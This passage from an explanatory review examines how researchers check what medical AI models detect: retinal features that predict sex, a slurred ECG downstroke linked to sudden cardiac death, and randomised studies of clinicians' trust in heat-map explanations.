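They then find the largest P value within its limit, and accept that hypothesis and every one with a smaller P value. The raw P values below are calculated from the published adjusted ones.

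| Rank | Measurement | Raw P | Limit | Adjusted P (raw P × 9 / rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nodes | 0.0015 | 0.0056 | 0.014 |
| 2 | Branches | 0.0035 | 0.0111 | 0.016 |
| 3 | Ring brightness | 0.0078 | 0.0167 | 0.023 |
| 4 | Total vessel length | 0.0200 | 0.0222 | 0.045 |
| 5 | Coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.0269 | 0.0278 | 0.048 |
| 6 | Disc area | 0.118 | 0.0333 | 0.177 |

The fifth result passes by less than 0.001. The Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056, would have accepted only the first two. It limits the chance of even one false finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg allows a few so that fewer real effects are missed.

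The published P values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only if it lies in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the team had stated the directions beforehand, but they halve the P values. With two-sided tests, ring brightness would have failed in the exploration set (P = 0.087), and only the node and branch counts would have passed both stages.

### Two eyes, eye length and pigment

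The 400 photographs came from 297 people, so about 103 people must have supplied both eyes. The tests treated every photograph as independent. In *Deep Learning of the Retina Enables Phenome- and Genome-Wide Analyses*, vessel density in the right and left eyes of 54,813 people had a correlation of 0.75, so a second eye adds much less information than a second person. At that correlation, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

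1 + (2 × 103 × 0.75) / 400 = 1.39

and the standard error by 18%. The raw P value for coverage in the upper outer quarter would rise from 0.027 to about 0.05, well over its limit. Total vessel length would fail too, and so would ring brightness if it is as similar between the two eyes. The node and branch counts would only just pass. Averaging each person's two eyes before testing would avoid the problem.

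Those two counts are almost a single finding, since a vessel graph with more nodes nearly always has more branches. Differences in eye length could also explain them. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, report average lengths of 23.71 mm in men and 23.28 mm in women on the Japanese island of Kumejima. A retinal camera covers a fixed angle, so a photograph of a longer eye shows slightly more retina at a slightly smaller scale. If vessels were equally dense in both sexes, photographs of eyes about 2% longer would show about 2% more vessel length, in pixels, and 4% more nodes. In the Vancouver photographs, men had 2.1% more vessel length and 5.0% more nodes.

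This rough calculation uses eye lengths from a different population. Still, the formulas for the counts don't correct for eye length, which could account for most of the difference. Measuring the eyes, or comparing men and women with eyes of the same length, would show whether it does.

Delavari and colleagues checked one other possible cause of the dark ring. Some healthy eyes have harmless irregularities beside the disc, such as a crescent of dark pigment. When the team excluded those eyes, the effect size fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the P value rose to 0.053. The smaller sample could explain the higher P value, as they point out. But in the 36 eyes with a pigmented crescent, the difference between the sexes was much larger, at 0.91, so crescents may account for part of the overall effect.

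### Fifteen minutes of training

The team then tested whether people could learn to see the differences. The participants were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, they saw one male and one female retina side by side and chose the male one, without feedback. They then had about 15 minutes of training, in which they watched a presentation that described and illustrated the verified differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards they took another 100-trial test without feedback.

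| Average share correct | Ophthalmologists | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice, with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance at first, and both gained about 14 percentage points, so the ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex. Professionals take years to acquire that skill, but novices in the research caught up quickly once someone explained the right feature to them.

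The result shows that a short lesson can teach people to see something in these photographs that separates men from women. This study scored answers against each patient's recorded sex, whereas the colon cancer study scored them by agreement with the clustering software.

It is less clear that people were using the five verified features. If a feature has effect size d, someone who measures it perfectly picks the man from a pair with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the node count, that is 58%. Using all five features would give 65% if they were independent. Counting nodes, branches and total length as one feature, which is more realistic, gives 62%. The participants scored 66% by eye. Either the test pairs differed more than the 400 verification photographs, or people had picked up other cues.

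They could have picked up such cues during the 50 practice pairs. Feedback alone can teach people to sort images by something they cannot describe, and the study had no group that practised without the presentation. There is reason to doubt that practice explains the whole gain, though. People who learn only from feedback start at 50%, so they would have to improve very fast to average 74% or 80% over 50 pairs, unless the practice pairs were easy.

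The other reason comes from an online quiz by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. The quiz also offered a tutorial, mainly about the angle between vessels, followed by 50 practice images with feedback. The 210 participants then averaged only 54% on 50 new images. Judging one photograph at a time is harder than comparing two, but 54% on single photographs corresponds to only about 56% on pairs. So that amount of practice doesn't reliably produce a large gain, at least with those photographs. A better design would randomly assign people to the presentation alone, feedback alone, both, or a sham lesson about features that had failed verification.

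The participants' scores after training were close to the network's AUCs, which measure its chance of ranking a male-female pair correctly. The team considers this consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. Similar scores are weak evidence for that, because people and the network may succeed on different pairs. Comparing their mistakes pair by pair would be more informative. The second test came straight after training, so how long the skill lasts is unknown.

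### Other explanations of the same signal

Several other groups have tried to find out how networks recognise sex in the retina. Their results agree best on the area around the optic disc.

Of the 42 measurements that Yamashita and colleagues used, 36 are colours at the fovea and at eight places around the disc, and the others describe vessel angles, the position of the fovea and the shape of the disc. They found that the area around the disc was greener in women. In young adults, it was also more tessellated in men, meaning that the larger vessels of the choroid (the layer behind the retina) showed through more. A greener area also looks brighter in a grey image, because the usual conversion gives green the most weight. The greener area in women therefore matches the brighter ring that Delavari and colleagues found in women.

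Using StylEx, Lang and colleagues similarly found that more visible choroidal vessels raised the predicted chance that a retina was male. The panel noted that earlier research pointed the other way, and suspected differences in eye length, short-sightedness or pigment in that dataset. But the StylEx result agrees in direction with what Yamashita and colleagues found in young adults. The BagNet study also found most of its evidence for "male" at the disc. So four quite different methods point to the same area, and three of them to a similar change in colour. Eye length may be a common cause here too. Yamashita and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Within each sex, a more masculine index still went with a longer eye, though weakly (correlations of −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women).

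The findings on vessels are less consistent. In *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the retinas of 6,843 people with no recorded disease, corrected for magnification and adjusted for multiple testing. They found slightly more complex branching in men, as in Vancouver. But men's vessels were narrower on average, whereas activation maximisation had produced thick vessels in the "male" images. Sex differences in the optic disc were small and mostly not significant, which is consistent with the failure of disc area in the verification set. Dieck and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues both found that the angles between the main vessels differ between the sexes, but Delavari and colleagues did not test angles.

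The fovea is the most puzzling part. Korot and colleagues think it matters because their network did much worse on eyes with foveal disease. Most of the BagNet's evidence for "female" also came from the macula. Yet Dieck and colleagues saw no clear structural difference there, and the vessel-free zone failed verification in Vancouver. The macula may differ between the sexes in ways that a flat photograph shows only indirectly. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's maculas are thinner, even after adjusting for eye length. It found no sex difference in the density of blood flow, but *Exploring the impact of age and gender on retinal and choroidal thickness* found denser foveal vessels in men.

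No single feature seems to be essential for predicting sex from retinal photographs. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it was still right 77.0% of the time, so it can work without much of the fine detail. Dieck and colleagues evened out broad differences in colour by subtracting a blurred copy from each photograph, and a network trained on the results was right 82.9% of the time. Like race in chest X-rays, sex appears to leave several overlapping traces in the retina.

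Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network recognized female retinas by a patchy pattern of light-sensitive cells. Such a pattern might arise because cells in women with two X chromosomes switch one of them off at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would lack the pattern. If the network relied on it, it should not have classified their retinas as female. It classified 33 of 36 as female, and the team rejected the idea.

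### Sex differences in diabetic retinopathy

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied the first half of the procedure to a disease. They selected 2,967 photographs of eyes with retinopathy and matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. A network pretrained on everyday photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75. The maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and large vessels in men. The team suggests that women with retinopathy may be at higher risk of macular oedema, and men at higher risk of the advanced form in which new vessels grow.

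They present this as a hypothesis that needs further research, and the evidence for it is weak. A map for "female" shows only what counted towards "female", so the two sets of maps could differ without any difference in the disease. The team stresses that its earlier maps of healthy eyes looked alike in men and women. But the BagNet had already shown the same split between disc and macula in a study that was not about retinopathy, so the network may have learned the ordinary sex differences again.

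Because the team matched men and women on severity, the dataset also can't show whether one sex develops the advanced form more often. A direct test, which wouldn't need a sex classifier, would follow men and women with early retinopathy and count how many of each develop oedema and how many develop new vessels.

### Measuring coverage

The Vancouver study did not establish that its network uses the verified features. The preprint argues that it must, since the hypotheses came from the network alone, but people chose them after looking at ambiguous pictures. One direct check would be to brighten or darken the ring by a fixed formula and rerun the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did with skin colour. Measuring coverage goes further and takes three comparisons on the same held-out photographs.

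**Regress the score on the feature.** If s is the model's score and F the feature, researchers fit

s = a + bF + error

and report R². They should do this separately for men and women. Otherwise anything that differs between the sexes will appear to drive a score that predicts sex. Yamashita and colleagues' index shows how misleading the combined figure can be. Its correlation with body height was −0.40 across everyone, but 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women. In Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, smokers had a clearly more masculine index than non-smokers, and that difference also disappeared within each sex. Far more men than women smoked.

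**Compare AUCs.** The feature's share of the model's performance above chance is

(AUC of the feature − 0.5) / (AUC of the model − 0.5)

The node count's effect size corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. Its performance above chance is 37% of the Vancouver network's, but only 18% of that of Poplin and colleagues' network. Yamashita and colleagues report an accuracy rate of 80.4% for their 42 measurements combined, but this appears to be an AUC of 0.804, which would be about 65% of the best network's performance above chance. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from different photographs. Even on the same photographs, a high share would show only that the feature could account for much of the model's performance.

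Researchers hold the feature fixed by pairing men and women who have nearly the same value of it, then calculate the model's AUC within those pairs. If the AUC drops from 0.73 to 0.50, the feature accounts for everything the model had found. If it drops only to 0.71, the feature accounts for 0.02 of the 0.23 above chance, or about 9%. A noisy measurement makes this share look too low, because people with the same measured value still differ in the feature itself.

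The results of the second and third comparisons can differ widely. A feature might predict sex fairly well even though the model's AUC hardly changes when the feature is held fixed. Then the model either has other evidence that is just as good or never used the feature. The regression within each sex helps distinguish these cases, because the scores of a model that does not use the feature should not vary with it, unless they vary with something correlated with it.

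Researchers can also add the feature to the model's score and see whether the prediction improves. If it does, the feature contains information that the score lacks. The University of Lausanne's *Combining AI and traditional eye image features improves disease and gene detection* reports that a retinal foundation model predicted disease more accurately when combined with traits that doctors already measure.

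Delavari and colleagues have published their network's outputs, the true labels and the retinal measurements. If the outputs and measurements cover the same photographs, anyone could calculate the coverage of the dark ring and the vessel counts without collecting new data.

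## A marker of sudden cardiac death, from model to hypothesis

Predicting sex from a retina has no clinical use, so getting the explanation right matters much less there than it does for sudden cardiac death. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues trained one network to predict these deaths from electrocardiograms, built a second to draw what the first responds to, and reduced part of the drawing to two numbers that anyone can calculate. Sendhil Mullainathan, a member of the team, had also co-written the study of police photographs. Many of the detailed analyses are in the *Peer Review File*, where *Nature* released the referees' reports and the team's replies.

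### Ejection fraction and the electrocardiogram

Doctors usually define sudden cardiac death as an unexpected death from a heart problem within an hour of the first symptoms. It kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. Many of these deaths begin with a dangerous rhythm in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver without pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can stop both with a shock, but only if a doctor has identified the patient as at risk in time to implant one.

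Doctors decide who gets a defibrillator mainly by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. It is usually measured with ultrasound, and a normal value is 55% to 70%. idw's *Plötzlicher Herztod* (2026) reports that European guidelines recommend a defibrillator for people who have symptoms of heart failure after a heart attack and an ejection fraction of 35% or less. But the ejection fraction describes how well the heart pumps, while the fatal event is electrical. In Obermeyer and colleagues' first Swedish results, only 21.7% of the sudden deaths were in people with a known low ejection fraction.

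An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through electrodes on the skin. The standard recording has twelve leads, which show the same heartbeats from different directions. Each beat begins with a small bump, the P wave. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the signal spreads through the ventricles, and a broader T wave appears as they recover. The upward part of the spike is the R wave, and a dip below the baseline after it is an S wave. Lead aVL shows the heart's activity from the upper left.

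Neural networks had predicted sudden death from ECGs before. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) used 1,827 recordings from 1,796 people in the Portland, Oregon, area who later died suddenly. Obermeyer's team also wanted to know which features of the ECG such a network uses.

### Death certificates and a locked data set

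The team linked 441,614 ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates. The label was sudden cardiac death within a year of the recording, so it did not depend on a cardiologist's reading of the trace. Death certificates can be wrong about the cause, and the team reports that some cardiologists would not have accepted them as the only measure.

Sudden death followed only about 0.5% of the recordings. To learn more from so few cases, the team trained its network on several tasks at once, as Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG* explains. The tasks included predicting sudden cardiac death in everyone, telling sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths among patients who died within a year, and recognising a low ejection fraction in patients who had had the ultrasound.

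The team randomly assigned 30% of the patients to training and 30% to produce all the results in its first submission to the journal. It kept the other 40% in a "lockbox" that nobody opened. If the paper moved ahead, the team would retrain the model in the same way on the combined 60%, freeze it, and repeat the main analyses on the lockbox patients. The team set out this plan in advance in its cover letter to the editor and accepted that the journal might change its mind after seeing the lockbox results.

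The study therefore has two sets of figures. Those in the last column come from Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

| | Review stage | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs tested | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| Patients | 29,108 | 35,885 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share flagged as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden death within a year, flagged group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
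| Sudden death within a year, low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC in the United States (dangerous rhythms) | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC in Taiwan (arrests caused by arrhythmia) | 0.769 | 0.767 |

Accuracy often falls when a model is tested on untouched data. Here it rose, probably because the final model was trained on about twice as many patients. This is good evidence that the original score did not come from tuning the model to the cases used to test it.

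Some people had several ECGs, so there were fewer deaths than recordings followed by death. A table of follow-up times in the *Peer Review File* lists 538 recordings followed by sudden death, from only 112 people, in a sample nearly the same size as the one used for the review-stage results. The flagged 1.8% contained about 96 such recordings, which may represent only a few dozen people. The locked set is only about a third larger, so the published 7.0% is probably also less certain than it looks.

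The flagged group is still clinically interesting because 86.1% of it had no known low ejection fraction. This is partly because most people never have the ultrasound that measures it. At the review stage, 77.5% of the sample had no ejection fraction on record. More tellingly, the published model also found a group with a normal measured ejection fraction and a yearly sudden death rate of 6.4%. Both markers miss most deaths, though. At the review stage, the model flagged 20.4% of the recordings that preceded a sudden death, and a low ejection fraction flagged 18.1%.

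### Other countries and a placebo outcome

In the American data, the outcome was a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation within a year, not death. A referee asked why the model predicted this outcome better in the United States (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where the team had trained it. The team replied that risk varies more among American patients, which makes them easier to rank. The standard deviation of predicted risk was 4.1 percentage points in the United States and 0.9 in Sweden. American hospitals also earn more when they document these rhythms, so the American labels may be more complete. The team tried to check this explanation but found too few Swedish heart-monitoring records.

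The model's ranking of patients transferred to the American data better than its threshold did. Another referee asked how a hospital could choose a threshold without knowing the spread of risk among its own patients, so the team applied the Swedish threshold, a predicted risk of 4%, unchanged. It flagged 22.6% of the American recordings. A dangerous rhythm followed 10.9% of the flagged recordings, a high rate, but no hospital could consider nearly a quarter of its ECG patients for a defibrillator.

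A model like this might simply be picking out people who are old or ill. To check, the team tested it on deaths that did not begin with an arrhythmia, which should also be more common in frail people. The team called this negative-control outcome a "placebo outcome". The comparison appears to come from the Taiwanese hospital data, which include detailed case reviews. The model separated future arrhythmic arrests from controls with an AUC of 0.769, but its AUC for non-arrhythmic cases was only 0.585 (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.662).

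This is one of the best checks in the study. If age or general illness explained the predictions, the two scores should have been much closer. The lower score is still slightly better than chance, since its interval excludes 0.5, so the model probably detects some general ill health as well. The Taiwanese sample has only about 67 arrhythmic cases among 4,107 recordings. A placebo outcome also cannot rule out a confounder that affects only arrhythmic deaths, such as a medicine that disturbs the heart's rhythm.

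In the Swedish data, dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of all events, which also included sudden deaths, among patients with higher predicted risk. A referee asked whether the model was picking out deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The team answered that people at the highest risk may die before anyone records the rhythm. In its simulation, about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the same pattern. This explanation is therefore possible, but only better monitoring of real patients could confirm it.

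### Morphing one heartbeat into another

To see what the network responded to, the team built a variational autoencoder, which compresses a heartbeat into a short code z and rebuilds it with a decoder D. Training arranges the codes so that those lying between real beats also decode into realistic ones. The team then took a real low-risk ECG and let the risk model f steer its code, much as MoPaDi altered tumour tiles. In symbols, a step of this kind is

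z_new = z + η × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

where η is a small step size. Thousands of such steps produce a counterfactual ECG, along with a film in which a cardiologist can watch the trace change.

Some of the changes were familiar and so act as positive controls. The axis, the overall direction of the electrical signal, turned to the left. The R wave also grew less than usual from one chest lead to the next, which can be a sign of coronary disease.

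One change was new to the team. In lead aVL, the low-risk beat rises to a peak, drops below the baseline and returns. In the high-risk beat, the downstroke is slurred, so it falls slowly and never goes below the baseline. A referee described the same change as a missing S wave. The choice of word affects what a later study would test, because "slurred" suggests measuring the steepness of the downstroke and "missing" suggests measuring its depth.

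Variational autoencoders tend to smooth away fine detail, so the generator could have added the slur. When a referee asked whether the finding was stable, the team replied that aVL had been the most visibly altered lead in several runs. The team had judged this by eye, so it still had to measure the slur in real ECGs.

### Two numbers for a slur

A digital ECG is a series of voltages v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. The first difference is the change from one voltage to the next, and the second difference is the change in that change:

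first difference = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ

second difference = vₜ₊₂ − 2vₜ₊₁ + vₜ

The first difference measures how steep the trace is, and the second difference measures how sharply it bends. In an invented example, a normal downstroke runs 10, 5, −2, 0 and a slurred one runs 10, 7, 4, 2. The average size of the first difference falls from 4.7 to 2.7, and that of the second from 5.5 to 0.5. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated measures of both kinds from the QRS complex in real recordings. If the slur is a real sign, low values should go with more sudden deaths.

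The team has not released the model's weights, citing uncertainty about how European data protection law applies. This disappointed one referee. Other researchers can still use this operational definition to test the slur in any ECG archive with linked death records.

The measures predict sudden death only weakly on their own. Each had an AUC of 0.58 in aVL, compared with 0.84 for the full model, so each achieved about 24% of the model's improvement over chance. Among the 1.8% of recordings ranked riskiest by the first difference in aVL, the sudden death rate was 1.4%, well above the average of 0.5% but far below the model's 6.1%. The team says it chose the measures to suggest ideas about physiology, not to predict deaths. That is reasonable, but the slur as measured leaves most of the model's performance unexplained.

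### Is the slur just a known sign?

A referee noted that a missing S wave in aVL often accompanies a block in the left anterior fascicle, one of the branches that carry the signal through the left ventricle. Cardiologists already recognise this block, partly because it turns the axis to the left. The team replied with regressions that included both a difference measure and the axis. They also adjusted for heart rate and for the duration of the main parts of the trace.

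The table shows how the yearly rate changes, in percentage points, when each predictor rises by one standard deviation. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome and measure in aVL | Difference measure | Axis, same regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death, first difference | −0.101 (0.025) | −0.082 (0.027) |
| Sudden death, second difference | −0.035 (0.027) | −0.072 (0.027) |
| Dangerous rhythm, first difference | −0.282 (0.033) | −0.325 (0.036) |
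| Dangerous rhythm, second difference | −0.116 (0.037) | −0.294 (0.036) |

The first difference adds information beyond what the axis provides. When it was one standard deviation lower, the sudden death rate was about 0.10 percentage points higher, a fifth of the average rate. The second difference in aVL was significantly associated with dangerous rhythms but not with sudden death. In leads II, aVR and V3, larger second differences were associated with more sudden deaths, opposite to the expected direction. The team concludes that the new measures add about as much as the axis does, which is fair for the first difference but not for the second.

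Even the first result is shakier than it looks, because the standard errors seem to treat every recording as a different person. If they were all independent, the standard error would be about

√(0.0052 × 0.9948 / 89,414) = 0.00024

or 0.024 percentage points, almost exactly the reported 0.025. But the people who died suddenly had supplied nearly five recordings each. If each person's recordings all gave the same value, the standard error would be roughly √4.8, or 2.2, times larger. The aVL result would then shrink from 4.0 standard errors to 1.8, just below the usual requirement of 1.96. This is a pessimistic assumption, since a person's recordings do vary. The first difference in leads III and V5 would still pass, at about 2.9.

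The adjustments listed in the *Peer Review File* also leave out age, sex and the height of the R wave. A small R wave falls less steeply than a tall one of the same duration. Unless the team scaled its measures to R-wave height, low values could partly reflect a weak signal at the skin, which obesity or lung disease can cause. Comparing people of the same age and sex with equally tall R waves would show how much the slur itself contributes.

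The team considered several other known signs. A longer climb from the start of the QRS complex to its peak has been linked to heart trouble, but high-risk traces did not have one. Notches in the QRS complex, which can follow a heart attack, should make the differences larger, not smaller. Faint signals after the QRS complex need special processing to detect and do not show on an ordinary ECG.

### Twelve leads, much the same information

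A referee was surprised that one lead could matter so much and asked how well each would do alone. The team calculated the two measures in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead. These are the AUCs for sudden death:

| Lead | First difference | Second difference | Network trained on this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| II | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
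| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| aVF | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| V1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| V2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| V4 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| V6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The team says the result challenged its belief that aVL would stand out. Most other leads do about as well as aVL, and III and V5 do slightly better. In the regressions for sudden death, the first difference had a larger effect in seven other leads than in aVL, though some of the gaps were tiny. The single-lead networks show the same redundancy as the chest X-ray ablations. Combining the leads helped most with the riskiest patients. The sudden death rate was 6.1% in the group flagged by the full model but below 5% in the group flagged by each single-lead network.

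People can see the change most easily in lead aVL, but much of the same information is available in other leads. The team takes this as a hint of a diffuse process in the heart muscle, but the evidence for that is weak. All twelve leads record the same heartbeats, and ECG machines derive six of them from the same three electrodes. Lead aVL, for example, equals lead I minus half of lead II. A fault in one part of the heart could therefore alter many leads at once.

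### The fibrosis hypothesis

The evidence so far supports the model claim and, with the reservations above, the association claim. The process claim is that fibrosis, fine scarring spread through the heart muscle, breaks up the electrical signal as it crosses the ventricles. The signal would then arrive late in some places and prolong the end of the QRS complex, and it could also allow a dangerous rhythm to start. One referee found the idea plausible but asked the team to label it speculative, and the team agreed.

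According to Code & Cure, the team also explained why the slur appeared in aVL: this lead faces the left side of the heart's base, where conduction may be failing. This local explanation is hard to reconcile with a diffuse process. If a change in one lead and a change in nearly every lead both support the hypothesis, the pattern across leads cannot test it.

Heart scans offer more independent evidence. Some of the high-risk patients had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis, according to Scientific American. However, these patients had high scores from the model, which responds to much besides the slur. Doctors also tend to order such scans for people whose hearts already worry them. A stronger study would compare people with and without the slur, matched for age, sex and ejection fraction, and have radiologists measure fibrosis without seeing the ECGs.

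Obermeyer calls the link preliminary and says biopsies have yet to confirm it. A biopsy shows the tissue directly, whereas doctors have to infer scarring from an MRI image. If people with the slur had no more fibrosis than matched people without it, the fibrosis hypothesis would fail, but the slur could still predict sudden death. If they had more, another disease might still be causing both the scarring and the electrical fault. Recordings from inside the heart could help show whether the electrical signal slows where the tissue is scarred.

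### Would a defibrillator help?

A correct explanation still would not show whom to treat. In the published study, high-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than expected. The expected rate came from a regression that accounted for the patients' high risk and, separately, for how people with defibrillators generally fare. The regression cannot fully correct for what doctors knew about patients when choosing whom to treat.

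As a positive control, the team applied the same method to people with a low ejection fraction and got a result close to that of the randomised trials. This agreement is only modest reassurance, because those trials are more than two decades old and defibrillators may help such patients less today. idw describes a newer analysis of 32,214 people with weakly pumping hearts after a heart attack. The survival benefit of defibrillators had shrunk over time and was no longer detectable in the most recent patients, whose data came from 2015 to 2020. A randomised trial will now test whether these patients still benefit.

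Another trial shows that choosing patients by a sensible risk marker does not guarantee that treatment will help them. *CMR GUIDE* (Bauersachs) describes the trial of the same name, which enrolled people with an ejection fraction of 36% to 50% and scar in the heart muscle. The trial missed its main goal of reducing sudden cardiovascular death or ventricular arrhythmia, though *CMR GUIDE Misses Primary Endpoint, Indicates Possible Cardiac Death Reduction With ICDs* (Selvanayagam, 2026) suggests a possible benefit in younger patients. If the fibrosis hypothesis is right, many people with the slur may resemble the trial's patients, although diffuse fibrosis may behave differently from their scars.

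### Reactions and the next studies

Since publication, commentators have welcomed the method but been cautious about using it to guide treatment. The biomedical engineer Changxin Lai reviewed the study for *Nature* and wrote a commentary on it. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, quotes Lai's view that even the most studied data may contain "unread messages". Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who worked on the Portland model, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose people for defibrillators. Obermeyer suggests using the ECG score to decide who needs further tests, and does not recommend a defibrillator based on the score alone.

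As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of the slur. Researchers could test it without new technology or implants by calculating the first difference in aVL in an existing archive, using one ECG per person, and adjusting for age, sex, axis and the height of the R wave. If the effect is as large as the review-stage estimate, they would need about 250 sudden deaths for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the Swedish rate, that means following nearly 50,000 people for a year. A clear null result in a study of that size would be strong evidence against the slur as an independent sign.

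Obermeyer's team plans to have clinicians notify people whose ECGs the model flags and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026). The patches could record dangerous rhythms that Swedish hospitals may have missed. If the team also fits patches to similar people whom the model did not flag, and measures the slur in everyone's ECG, the study could show whether the slur precedes those rhythms.

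## How to tell a checkable claim from a story told afterwards

Obermeyer's team published a way to calculate the slur, so anyone with old electrocardiograms and linked death records can test it. Many explanations of medical AI, by contrast, consist only of a highlighted image and a sentence about why the highlighted part makes sense. Critics argue that such explanations are worth little.

The best-known version of this argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, which Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published in 2021. Explainable AI refers to methods that give reasons for a model's output. The article is mainly about doctors treating individual patients, and it recommends testing a model thoroughly instead of relying on explanations of its decisions. MIT News, summarising work that Ghassemi co-wrote, reports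 that these methods can describe roughly how a system works overall, but that their explanations of single decisions are unreliable or superficial.

An expert's sense that an explanation fits is no evidence that it is correct if three premises hold. The premises are that experts fill the gaps in an explanation with what they already believe, that they accept a plausible account whether or not it is true, and that equally accurate models can yield different accounts.

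### Filling the gaps

Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray with a heat map over part of the lung. The model may have responded to a cloudy area that a doctor would call pneumonia, to the edge of the heart, or to a texture from the X-ray machine. The map fits all three, so the doctor has to choose between them. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* makes the same point and warns of confirmation bias, because people tend to choose the interpretation that supports what they already think.

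*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* uses two terms from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces the user. A doctor can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

The premise is clearly right about what a map leaves out, but there is less evidence about how readily experts fill the gap. *MiMICRI*, which describes a tool for altering heart scans, cites an earlier study whose participants were quick to rationalise explanations without questioning them. But one of *MiMICRI*'s medical experts objected that an altered scan did not look like a real person.

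### How clinicians respond to bad explanations

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's worry that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. Several randomised experiments are relevant to this concern.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps as well.

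In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a clinician who used them to check the model should have become suspicious.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
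|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore found no clear benefit, but the maps could still recover more than half of the loss. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding attribution maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

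*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared physicians' trust in local explanations, which mark part of the X-ray, and global ones, which refer to similar past cases. According to Healthcare in Europe, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant. They trusted local explanations more, whether or not the advice was correct, although the result only just reached significance (adjusted P = 0.048).

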